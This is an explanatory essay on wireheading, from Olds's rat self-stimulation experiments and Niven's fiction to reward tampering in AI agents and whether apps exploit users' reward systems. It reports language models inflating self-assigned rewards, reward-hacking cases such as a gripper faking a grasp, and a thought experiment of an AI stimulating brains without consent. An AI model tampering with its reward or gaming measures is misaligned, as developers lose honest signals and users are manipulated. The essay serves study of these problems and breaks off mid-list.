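# Wireheading of people by AI products: what the concept covers and how it differs from ordinary misalignment

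## What wireheading is and how the idea reached AI

Wireheading means raising a reward signal directly, without the good that the signal normally indicates. In an animal, the signal is activity in the parts of the brain that make it repeat what it has just done, and the good is something like food or a mate. In an AI agent (a program that acts and learns from the results), the signal is a number, and the good is the work its developers built it to do. Some writers also use the word when an AI product, such as a social media feed or a chatbot, raises its users' reward responses and leaves them no better off. This is human wireheading, and people disagree about whether any existing product does it.

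### The rats

The idea began at McGill University in the 1950s with James Olds and Peter Milner. In a passage reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalled that the plan was to explore a part of the mid-brain that controls sleep. The two had not set out to find a reward centre, but a group at Yale had just located an area where stimulation made an animal avoid whatever had triggered it, and Olds wanted to know whether there were also areas where an animal would seek stimulation.

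James Olds discovered partly by luck that electrical stimulation of the brain could be rewarding. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999), he had a rat loose in an open field and was using a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. The next step was a box in which the rat could turn on the current itself. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would keep pressing a lever when all it delivered was a brief pulse to the septal area, a region deep in the front half of the brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the effect was about as strong as that of natural rewards, and the two men inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

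Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gave more detailed numbers. A pair of fine silver wires, insulated except at the tips, ran through the rat's skull to a chosen point in the brain. Stepping on a pedal sent current through the wires for at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. It got nothing else for pressing. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was where they stood to look out of the box's only opening, and then about five times an hour or less. When the current was rewarding, they pressed 200 or more times in the first hour. When it was punishing, they pressed two or three times and then stopped.

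How often a rat pressed depended on where the wires ended. Rates reached 7,000 presses an hour in one part of the midbrain tegmentum and were often around 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus. They were between 400 and 1,100 further forward in the hypothalamus, and about 200 at the front of the forebrain.

Olds considered whether the pressing was a sort of tic caused by sitting in a small box, so he made rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took an average of over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had received no current before each day's first run, so they were heading for something they remembered.

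These results damaged the leading theory of the time, which held that a reward is only ever the easing of a need: eating is rewarding because it reduces hunger. Here was a reward that eased no need at all. Olds thought the current was exciting the same cells that food and sex normally excite, and if he was right, an experimenter can have the signal without the thing it signals. (Olds counted presses, and whether the rats felt any pleasure is a separate question.)

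Popular accounts tend to combine results from different experiments. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, describes rats that pressed thousands of times an hour for current to the hypothalamus. Some did, by Olds's count, but a rat with its electrode in the septal area, the region in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed about 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day. When it had the pedal for a full 24 hours, it still pressed only about 1,000 times, apparently because it was sated. In an early attempt at a random sample of 76 points, stimulation made rats come back for more at 36, made them stay away at 11, and had no motivational effect at 29.

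The famous stories best match the results from the hypothalamus, where Olds saw no satiation. One animal pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) cites the 1954 paper for the claim that the rats gave up food, as do many others in some form. In 1958, Olds described a test that compared separate groups of rats, in which no rat had to choose between food and brain current. To reach their reward, the rats had to cross a grid that gave painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats running for brain current put up with more pain than rats running for food after a day without eating. In some cases, the drive for current seemed at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

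In 1965, Spies reported giving hungry rats a real choice between food and current. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, which researchers then called the "feeding center", took the current even after long food deprivation, while those with electrodes elsewhere showed no such preference. Routtenberg and Lindy reported self-starvation the same year, in rats that could press the lever as they liked. Spies suggested that the current activated the mechanism that registers eating, and so relieved hunger without food. If so, these rats are the purest case of wireheading in the literature, but also an unusual one, because the effect depended on stimulating the particular part of the brain that registers eating.

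### The word

"Wirehead" comes from the American science fiction writer Larry Niven. The story usually credited with it appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Organlegging* records that it became "Death by Ecstasy" in a collection later that year. In the opening, which AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* reprints, a detective in 2123 finds an old friend dead in an armchair, grinning, with a cord running from the top of his head to a wall socket. The device on his head is a "droud". Niven calls its user a "current addict" in the opening pages, and uses "wirehead" for such people in his stories set in the same fictional universe. He explains the habit by referring to the rats, in the version where they press until they die.

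The friend has starved. According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), people in this future mostly blame current addicts for their own addiction, because nobody buys a droud without knowing what it does. But this man did not choose it. Someone who wanted him dead wired him up so that he could not get away. Niven's later *Ringworld* novels add the tasp, which has the same effect from a distance, without an implant. So from early on, the fiction included both people who wirehead themselves and people who are wireheaded by others.

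### Reward in a machine

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. A program learning a video game starts by pressing buttons mostly at random. When the score goes up, the training procedure adjusts the program to make it slightly more likely to repeat what it just did. After enough rounds, it plays well. The score is the reward, and the rat at its pedal learned in much the same way.

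The procedure responds only to the number. That number comes from a source such as a sensor, a scoring program or a person giving marks, and the route from the world to the number is the reward channel. An agent that can interfere with the channel can get more reward either by doing the task better or by interfering with the channel to raise the number. Theorists borrowed Niven's word for the second. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (2011), an early formal treatment, examined what various kinds of ideal agent would do if they could alter their own inputs.

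Africa and Ting give a short proof that tampering earns more reward than honest work whenever it is available. They assume that the reward at each step cannot exceed 1, that honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1 because nobody does the task perfectly, and that the agent can always take an action that sets its measured reward to 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. An agent that tampers at every step therefore collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − *r*.

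The algebra is easy because the proof makes strong assumptions, namely that tampering works perfectly, is always available and carries no penalty. The proof also describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may never find.

The experiment used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. In one version of the training, the reward was an outside score. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but that grade did not count toward the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

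The result was clearest on summaries. When its own grade was the reward, the Llama model's reward soon reached about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy was near 0.05. Under outside scoring, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, but still by about 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward, so more than half of the inflation occurred without the incentive. On film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, self-rewarding models inflated their grades by only about 0.20.

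The experimenters also gave the models control over their own grades, so the study is weak evidence about whether a model would seek that control itself. Mistral still got about three quarters of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, which shows that a system can wirehead and do its job at the same time.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and misalignment

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they really want. For example, a video site that wants to show people worthwhile videos trains its software to increase watch time, because it can't measure how worthwhile a video is. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure hard. Exam results, for instance, are a decent guide to a school's quality, but they become less reliable if teachers spend the whole year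 drilling students for the exam.

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on its reward function in a way its designers did not want. In a case that Africa and Ting cite, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They count wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. In most reward hacking, as they see it, the measuring system works as designed but measures the wrong thing, so the remedy is a better measure. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measuring system, and the remedy is to prevent the agent from reaching it. The gripper is close to the line between the two because it blocked the camera's view without altering the camera.

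Ordinary misalignment is a broader concept, in which a system pursues something other than what its developer intended, either because the developer specified the objective badly or because the system learned a different goal. For instance, a program meant to pick good job applicants might learn to pick people who resemble the firm's past hires. That could do a lot of harm without raising anyone's reward responses.

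### From the agent's reward to the user's

In all of these cases the agent tampers with its own reward, but in an old thought experiment an AI does something similar to people. LessWrong's *Wireheading*, a wiki entry on a forum where much early writing about AI risk appeared, describes developers who program a very capable AI to increase human happiness. They have in mind friendship, health, interesting work and whatever else makes people happy, but their instruction mentions only the feeling. Because those things are slow and hard to provide, the AI would satisfy the instruction faster and more completely by stimulating everyone's brain directly, with or without their consent.

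The entry takes its reasoning from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. On his account, human pleasure is roughly what it feels like when the brain judges that things are going well. Because that judgment depends on chemistry, it can be triggered even when things aren't going well. Triggering it this way is much easier than giving people what they value, so a system that optimizes only for pleasure will do that instead. The same problem arises with nicer feelings, since an AI instructed to increase love could make people feel in love all day without being in love with anyone.

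In this scenario, the AI's own reward channel is intact. The AI is good at pursuing a bad proxy objective, which looks to its developers like ordinary misalignment, but the reward signal it manipulates is inside its users.

No feed or chatbot can do anything like this, and the claim about present-day products is much milder. It relies on a looser sense of the word, also recorded on LessWrong, which covers any method that produces a good feeling directly but "fails to realize what we value". The entry's examples are cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling. This sense extends easily to software. The essay *whats wrong with being wirehead* (2013) raised the suspicion, without evidence, that "the wireheading has already begun in subtle ways". LessWrong users have since filed posts about loot boxes (random prizes in video games) and quitting the social internet under the same heading.

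The argument is roughly that a company cannot observe whether its product makes a user's life better, so it trains the product on what it can observe, such as clicks, minutes of use and ratings. These depend partly on the user's reward responses, because people open what attracts them and rate highly what pleases them. Software that optimises these numbers hard will find whatever triggers those responses most easily. By Goodhart's law, at some point this will no longer be what is good for the user.

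Each step is plausible, but none is guaranteed. The comparison with the rats is also imperfect in an important way, because the pedal delivered only current, whereas a feed delivers posts, some of them worth reading, and a chatbot's praise is sometimes deserved. Olds could rely on counting presses because the rats had only one thing to press for. Someone who opens an app fifty times a day might be doing what the rats did, or might be reading frequent messages from a sister in hospital.

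## How human reward works and where products can exploit it

Olds's counts did not show whether his rats felt any pleasure. Neuroscientists now separate reward into learning, which adjusts behaviour after a good or bad result; wanting, the drive to seek something; and liking, the pleasure of having it. The three usually rise and fall together, but when they don't, a product can affect one without changing the others.

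### Learning from prediction errors

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The neuroscientist Redish explains it with a soda machine in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021). A customer who pays for one soda and gets two will be more willing to use the machine again, and a customer who gets nothing will be less willing. A customer who gets exactly one soda learns nothing new about the machine but still enjoys the drink.

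Temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science, turns this into arithmetic. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward is still to come from each situation. When it moves from a situation *s* to the next one, *s′*, and receives a reward R, it calculates the error δ:

δ = γ[R + V(*s′*)] − V(*s*)

It then corrects the old estimate by a fraction of that error:

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + ηδ

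As in the tampering proof, γ shrinks rewards that come later; η is the learning rate.

Suppose a phone chimes and then a message from a friend arrives. The message is worth 10, nothing comes after it, η is 0.5, and the delay is so short that γ can be 1. Nobody can predict when the phone will chime, so the value of the moment before the chime stays at about 0.

| Trial | Value of the chime before | Error at the chime | Error at the message | Value of the chime after |
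|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 9.375 |

On the first trial, all of the surprise comes with the message. By the fourth, most of it comes with the chime, and the message changes the learner's predictions very little, however welcome it is. If the phone then chimes and no message follows, the prediction error is −9.375 and the value of the chime drops to about 4.7.

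In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's team found this pattern in the monkey brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The cells fired in a burst when the monkeys received an unexpected reward. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the reward, the cells fired at the cue instead. In 1996, Read Montague and colleagues pointed out that these bursts resembled δ, and many models of addiction build on that similarity.

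### Wanting and liking

Experiments on rats led Robinson and Berridge to abandon the view, held by most researchers for years, that dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). Rats can't report enjoyment, but they show it by licking their lips at a sweet taste, and they gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. If dopamine produced pleasure, drugs that block it should have weakened the reaction to sweetness, but they had no effect on it.

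The experimenters then used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. Rats that lost 98 to 99% of it never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. Yet when sweet liquid ran into their mouths, they licked their lips as usual. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", their term for a pull that a cue can exert on someone who has no conscious desire for the thing. Liking depends on other mechanisms, including the brain's own opioids. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* identifies the rodent "hotspots" that generate liking as small areas of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, both deep in the brain.

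In people, too, lowering dopamine reduces how much they want a reward but not how much they like it. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who seem indifferent to rewards still give milkshakes normal ratings. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45% of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use.

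In one extreme experiment, rats came to want something that only hurt them. Whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks, the experimenters stimulated its amygdala, a region that feeds into the wanting system. Ordinary rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed a barrier to reach it.

Human addiction is rarely so stark. In a ten-year study of heavy drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. So a person can want something too much and still enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory here, and rival researchers put more weight on the misery of withdrawal. But that dispute is mostly about why addicts keep using drugs, and the narrower claim that dopamine is not pleasure has much wider support.

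### The people with electrodes

If wanting and liking can separate, a rat that presses a lever 5,000 times an hour may not be enjoying it. Researchers can at least ask people whether they enjoy what they keep doing.

The best-known case is B-19, a depressed 24-year-old psychiatric patient in New Orleans whose psychiatrist, Robert Heath, also hoped to "cure" him of being gay. BBC's *The science of addiction* dates the experiment to 1970 and calls it shabby and shameful. Heath implanted electrodes at nine sites in B-19's brain and, according to HuffPost, only the one in the septal area felt pleasant. Heath then gave him a button so he could stimulate himself.

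Published accounts disagree about how often B-19 pressed the button. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* gives about 1,500 presses in a three-hour session, or one every 7 seconds or so, while Gizmodo gives 850, or about one every 13 seconds. Heath reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", and B-19 protested vigorously when the session ended. Most people took this as proof of intense pleasure.

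Berridge reviewed the records in 2004 and, according to Gizmodo, concluded that B-19 had enjoyed himself less than his button-pressing suggested. Berridge told the BBC that the current made B-19 very aroused and gave him a compulsion to masturbate. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* says Heath reported in 1964 that stimulating the septal region had aroused 54 patients to varying degrees but had never produced an orgasm. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether the patients felt pleasure or only a craving for more current. Heath had already observed in 1963 that the stimulation people worked hardest for was not always the most pleasant. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a summary on a web forum, says that transcripts of such sessions mostly show wanting, though in a few cases people did like the current.

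A 1986 case report described a woman who compulsively stimulated her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, through an electrode. *The Erotic Button*, a blog post that appears to retell the same case, says that she kept the device on all day and turned the power up and down between 75% and 100%. She described an erotic sensation and a "pleasant discomfort", but her life was deteriorating.

Stimulation may still give pleasure, despite these two cases. B-19 said it did, and nobody can now check. But Niven's grinning current addict is based on a guess that the rats felt pleasure, and these patients give reason to doubt it. Return visits and hours of use, like lever presses, don't show whether people like a product, so a company that wants to know has to ask them, as researchers did in one trial of chatbot users.

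### An error that learning cannot cancel

In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, considered what would happen to a temporal-difference learner if a chemical produced the error signal by itself. Cocaine raises dopamine directly. If dopamine carries δ, each dose registers as better than expected, even when the user knew exactly what to expect. With the notation for delay left out, his formula is:

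δ = max{γ[R + V(*s′*)] − V(*s*) + D, D}

D is the surge that the drug adds, and "max" picks the larger of the two quantities, so the error never falls below D.

If a drug worth 10 as a reward replaces the friend's message, and its D is 0.25 (the same proportion as in Redish's simulations), the cue's value rises much as it did for the phone and passes 10 on the sixth dose. Learning would have stopped by then for an ordinary reward, but the drug keeps the error at 0.25, so each dose adds another 0.125. After about 80 more doses, the value reaches 20, twice what the drug is worth.

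V grows without limit only because of that minimum. Without it, the error would be 10 − V + 0.25, which falls to zero when V reaches 10.25. V would stop rising there, with the user overrating the drug by 2.5%. The model's claim that no amount of expectation can cancel the drug's signal therefore matters much more than its claim that the drug adds to the signal.

Some evidence fits Redish's model. In rats trained to expect cocaine after a sound and a light, dopamine rose both at the signal and at the drug, whereas a fully predicted natural reward should produce a rise only at the signal. The model also implies that an effect called blocking should not happen with cocaine. In blocking, rats that have already learned that a light predicts food learn little about a tone added later, because the food is no surprise. But Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that blocking did happen with cocaine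 in rats.

The review *Disordered gambling* describes the evidence for the double dopamine signal as less clear in humans than in animals. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values rise forever, since the body compensates for drugs. He ran a version of his model in which dopamine lost 1% of its effect with each dose. The values stayed finite, and the simulated addict behaved in much the same way.

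There is no evidence that anything on a screen can supply a D. A post or a message reaches the dopamine cells through the eyes and ears, and the brain can learn to predict it, as it learned to predict the message after the chime. On this account, a feed is in the same category as the soda machine.

*Disordered gambling* notes that Redish's model seems to give drugs a unique power to create addiction, yet people also become addicted to slot machines, which deliver no drug. Addiction must therefore have at least one other cause. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, propose a dopamine mechanism that would make any long-standing reward habit hard to resist, including gambling, but it is still a theoretical model.

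A simpler possibility is that the reward comes immediately and the harm comes later. Redish's 2021 chapter gives the usual formula for how people and animals discount delay, in which a reward *d* hours away keeps 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. Suppose *k* is 0.25, and a person at eleven at night can watch another video, worth 5 now, or feel rested in the morning, worth 10 but eight hours away. The delay reduces the value of feeling rested to 3.3, so the person watches the video. At noon, the same two options were worth 1.3 and 1.7, so the person had sincerely planned to go to bed. This explanation doesn't depend on any particular brain chemical, and the effect benefits any product that is within reach at eleven at night.

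Even a simple program can learn to favor a large immediate reward that does harm later. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) trained software to play Snake, a game in which each seed the snake eats makes it longer and harder to steer. They added a "drug" fruit that gave a larger reward than a seed but lengthened the snake by four or eight squares instead of one. The programs ate slightly more drugs than seeds and scored worse than programs for which the fruit gave no reward. This is a toy result, and the poor scores may partly reflect training that got stuck before finding a good strategy.

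### Unpredictable rewards and social ones

Psychologists call the rule that connects actions to rewards a schedule. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of actions, so a gambler who pulls the lever twice as often wins about twice as often. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time. Checking for messages is closer to an interval schedule, because someone who checks more often sees messages sooner but doesn't make friends write more. Pulling down a feed to refresh it is somewhere in between.

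Either kind can be unpredictable, and then the prediction errors never stop. Suppose a message follows the chime only half the time. The chime's value settles around 5, so each message brings an error of about +5 and each missing message an error of about −5. These continuing errors are a little like those caused by Redish's drug, but they average out to zero, so the chime's value doesn't keep growing.

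Robinson and Berridge report that a cue followed by a reward half the time attracted rats more than a cue that always delivered, although the formula implies that it should attract them about half as much. They think that uncertainty increases wanting, and in other experiments they review, it made rats more responsive to amphetamine. If the same holds for people and their phones, an unreliable feed might draw someone more strongly than a reliably good one. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments used rats, and the human evidence they cite comes from problem gamblers.

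Social approval works as a reward too. Brain scans show that likes and other social rewards engage much the same regions as food or money. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) also note in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that quite different pleasures share much of their circuitry. This makes likes a plausible source of reinforcement, but shared regions are weak evidence of how strong that reinforcement is.

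### Likes and the timing of posts

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested the popular comparison between social media and a Skinner box, where an animal presses a lever for rewards. They tried to explain the time between a person's posts, using just over a million posts from 4,168 people. Of these people, 2,039 were on Instagram and the rest were on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

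In one model of social media posting, posting again soon takes effort, while waiting means missing the likes that another post would have received. The more likes a person has been getting, the more they lose by waiting. After each post, the model shortens or lengthens the gap before the next one, based on the effort involved and the difference between the likes the person received and the likes they had come to expect.

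The reward-based model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady rate. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the model's estimate of a user's recent reward was high rather than low. On the forums, the gap was 8%, 16% and 18% shorter.

Such data can't rule out that something else drives both likes and posting, so the team also ran an experiment. They gave 176 people 25 minutes to post memes as often as they wanted. Each post received 0 to 9 likes, supposedly from other users, in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. This is the best evidence in the paper that likes change behaviour, though the effect is modest and comes from a single artificial session.

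These results don't show what was happening in anyone's brain, as Lindström and colleagues acknowledge. Their model comes from a theory in which the background level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward, but they measured only when people posted and how many likes they got. A gardener whose roses get fifty likes may post more because the number is reinforcing, or because she has sensibly concluded that people want to see her roses. Either would shorten the gap between her posts. The study covers only posting, so it can't explain why people scroll.

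In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 2,696 Twitter users and added a habit component, in which people keep posting at their recent pace regardless of the likes they get. A mixture of reward learning and habit fitted the data better than either one alone, and better than the 2021 model. More frequent posters relied slightly more on habit. The study found no link between the balance of the two and how happy users said they were, but it may have been too small to detect one.

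### Habits that nobody wanted

A product can train people to do something they never set out to do, because reinforcement does not depend on intention. Redish defines reinforcement as any mechanism that makes an agent more likely to return to an action. It acts on whatever the person happened to be doing.

A commuter might take out her phone to check the time of her train and find a funny message from a friend. The message is better than she expected, and this positive prediction error raises the value her brain assigns to taking out her phone on a station platform. After a few weeks of such messages, she takes it out even when she already knows the time of the train. She never went looking for the messages and may not have noticed the habit, which by then may persist on days when nobody writes.

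People can even work for a reward they can't detect. In a study Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had tried both equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they believed was a placebo, but wouldn't work for an actual placebo. These were experienced drug users, and an undetectable dose of cocaine is very different from a notification. Still, asking people why they keep doing something may not reveal the reason.

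*Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) models how this could leave a person divided. In this model, drugs gradually bias the low-level processes that run habits, while the person's considered opinion of the drug stays low. Researchers dispute how much of addiction is habit in this sense. Robinson and Berridge point out that addicts show great ingenuity in finding money and dealers, which doesn't look automatic, and Shimomura and colleagues say that human studies have not convincingly supported the habit theories. Habit explains why someone unlocks a phone absent-mindedly better than it explains why someone loses a house to an addiction.

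### From the electrode to the feed

Some routes into the reward system bypass more of its usual inputs than others. An electrode bypasses nearly all of them, because its current excites the cells around the tip whatever the person sees or expects. A drug is less precise because it spreads through the blood, but it also acts on brain cells without going through the senses.

The next most direct route would be a picture or sound that a computer has tuned using recordings from the brain it is meant to affect. Researchers have done this with pictures in monkeys, though not to affect their reward systems. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial neural network to design images that drove cells in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, harder than natural pictures had. The same year, Ponce and colleagues used a program that evolved images by keeping those that made cells in the inferotemporal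 cortex fire most. Both areas help the animal recognise shapes and objects, and making one of their cells fire hard doesn't make a monkey want to see the picture again.

Doing the same to dopamine cells would probably be harder, because their response to a picture depends on what it predicts and fades as the reward becomes familiar. The picture that excites them most at first might have little effect a few days later.

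Ordinary content is the least direct way to affect reward, because it works only through what people see and hear and how they interpret it. A feed that learns from clicks and watch time is a crude version of the monkey experiments. It uses behaviour instead of electrodes and learns from far more subjects.

However, how directly something acts on the reward system is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Robinson and Berridge cite figures of 25 to 40% of people who try heroin becoming addicted and under 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain going on to problematic use, even though the drugs act equally directly in both groups. A weak influence that acts for hours every day could matter more than a strong one that few people encounter.

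Popular claims about "dopamine hits" from apps go well beyond this evidence. The studies of posting measured behaviour, and the brain scans of people receiving likes measured blood flow, rather than dopamine. An unexpected message from a friend probably does make dopamine cells fire, as an unexpected second soda would. This doesn't mean that the message is pleasurable, since dopamine is not pleasure, or that it acts like cocaine, since expectation can cancel the response to a message.

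The nearest thing to direct support comes from people with severe problems. In compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive pornography use, brain regions tied to wanting respond unusually strongly to the relevant cues. Robinson and Berridge now think some people may be prone to such responses without taking any drug. That could well include a few heavy users of feeds or chatbots, but we can't infer much from this about the typical person who checks their phone too often. To settle that, researchers would have to measure dopamine in ordinary users while they used an app, and compare the result with the response to a drug and to a pleasant surprise away from the screen.

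## What counts as wireheading a person, and how it differs from ordinary misalignment

To tell whether an app has wireheaded a user, we would have to know what she got out of it and what she values. A complete record of her dopamine would not be enough, because a surprise message from a friend and a surprise prize in a game might produce the same burst, and perhaps only the message is worth having. To tell wireheading from ordinary misalignment, we would also have to know what the developer was trying to do, since an app can leave its users worse off whether it fails to do what the developer intended or does exactly that.

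### Four gaps

Developers can only train software on an objective they have written down, which may not match what they intended. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, split the job of giving an AI system a goal into working out what one wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone assistant to "call Jon", meaning his brother, whom he has listed as Jonathan. It calls his boss instead, at 11 p.m.

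What a system learns from training can also differ from its objective. Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who wants a hiring program free of racial bias and deletes race from the training data, but the program learns the same bias from names, addresses and schools.

There is also a gap between what triggers a user's reward responses and what she values. She can come to want something more without liking it more, and she can want and like something that she would not approve of on reflection. Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person, but her own considered judgment is a reasonable standard to start with.

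The last gap is between the developer's interest and the user's. A company may earn more from an hour a user regrets than from ten minutes she enjoys. The MIT Technology Review opinion piece *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans* argues that the big AI companies have no bad intentions, but that their share prices reward traffic, consumption and addiction.

Ordinary misalignment arises between the developer and the software, when the objective doesn't capture what the developer intended or the system fails to follow it. Human wireheading depends on the gap inside the user, and it can happen even when the software does exactly what its developer intended. The conflict of interest between developer and user isn't part of the definition of wireheading, but it helps explain why nobody corrects it.

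### Two clips

Suppose a video app can show a user one of two clips tonight. She would watch clip A for 10 minutes and tomorrow rate it 8 out of 10. She would watch clip B for 25 minutes and tomorrow rate it 3. The app shows an advert every five minutes, which makes two for A and five for B, so the developer wants people to watch for as long as possible.

In one version of the app, a bug keeps the timer running after clip A has finished and the user has walked away, so the app records 30 minutes for A. The software has learned to maximise recorded minutes, so it shows her A. This is ordinary misalignment, because the developer wanted 25 minutes of viewing and got 10. The user enjoyed those 10 minutes and still has most of her evening.

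Then an engineer fixes the timer. The app now records 10 minutes for A and 25 for B, so it shows her B. The app's behaviour now matches both its training objective and the developer's intention, but the user is worse off than when the timer was broken.

Whether B wireheaded her depends on why she kept watching, which the app's record of 25 minutes doesn't show. B could be a boiler repair guide that she watched to the end because her boiler was broken and rated 3 because the repair didn't work. In that case it is just a bad video. Or B could be a countdown of "shocking moments" in which every entry ends with the promise of a better one. If she kept watching for the next entry, enjoyed few of them and was annoyed with herself afterwards, then B raised her wanting and gave her little in return.

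Multiplying her rating by the minutes can also mislead, because it counts every extra minute of a mediocre clip as a gain and ignores what she could have done with the other 15 minutes. Here it gives 80 for A and 75 for B, so A narrowly wins. If she had given B a 4, B would win by 100 to 80, although she still thought it was poor. It would be better to ask her whether she is glad she spent the time that way.

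The example assumes that the developer wanted watch time itself. If the developer wanted to show people worthwhile videos and used watch time as a proxy, showing B would also be ordinary misalignment. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar pair of cases, in which a developer called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, they call this a failure of direct alignment, meaning that the system does not serve its operator's goals. If he finds out and carries on, they call it a failure of social alignment, meaning that the system serves him at the expense of society.

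Mark's software is the same in both cases. Whether it is misaligned in the ordinary sense depends on what Mark, its developer, wants, and that could change from one day to the next. His wishes don't affect whether clip B wireheaded the user.

### Existing definitions

Wireheading has no settled definition, even for machines. Behzadan and colleagues define it as behaviour that maximises reward in ways that don't fit the system's long-term objectives, which is broad enough to cover almost any short-sighted behaviour. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) extends the word to addictive drugs, which the looser sense recorded on LessWrong also covers.

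In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. He counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, or builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a failure of alignment, but he doesn't consider it a clear case of wireheading, because it really would raise the air pressure.

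He defines wireheading as an agent manipulating a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards the goal the channel is meant to measure, so that the channel no longer measures it. He calls a channel narrow when the measuring system is much smaller than what it measures. Narrowness has no sharp boundary, since the domes could grow until they merged into one dome around the planet. He says that teaching to the test, a standard case of Goodhart's law, usually isn't wireheading because the teachers are still drilling skills and facts.

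The definition applies fairly well to people. For example, someone may want friendship and measure it by the feeling that somebody likes them. A chatbot can produce that feeling in a few sentences, but the feeling is only a small part of friendship, since a friend also remembers things, turns up and sometimes disagrees.

But Armstrong adds that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If all we want is a high score, an AI that raises the score by any means has done what we wanted. By the same reasoning, if all a user wants from a comedy clip is to laugh, a clip that makes her laugh can't be wireheading her, because her laughter is the goal itself, not a proxy for something else she wants.

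Whether something counts as wireheading also depends on how much the score stands for. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent learned to sail in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Armstrong doubts that this is wireheading, because hitting targets is most of what there is to do in the game. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if an agent did something similar in SimCity, where the score stands for the running of a whole city. A puzzle app is more like CoastRunners, while an app that supplies someone's news, jokes and contact with friends is more like SimCity, since minutes of use are a very narrow measure of all that.

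Gao is stricter. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates four things that people call by the same name:

- In specification gaming, the agent changes the world so that it scores highly in a way its creators did not intend.
- In input tampering, it feeds its reward function the same inputs that a good outcome would produce. Virtual reality is one of Gao's examples.
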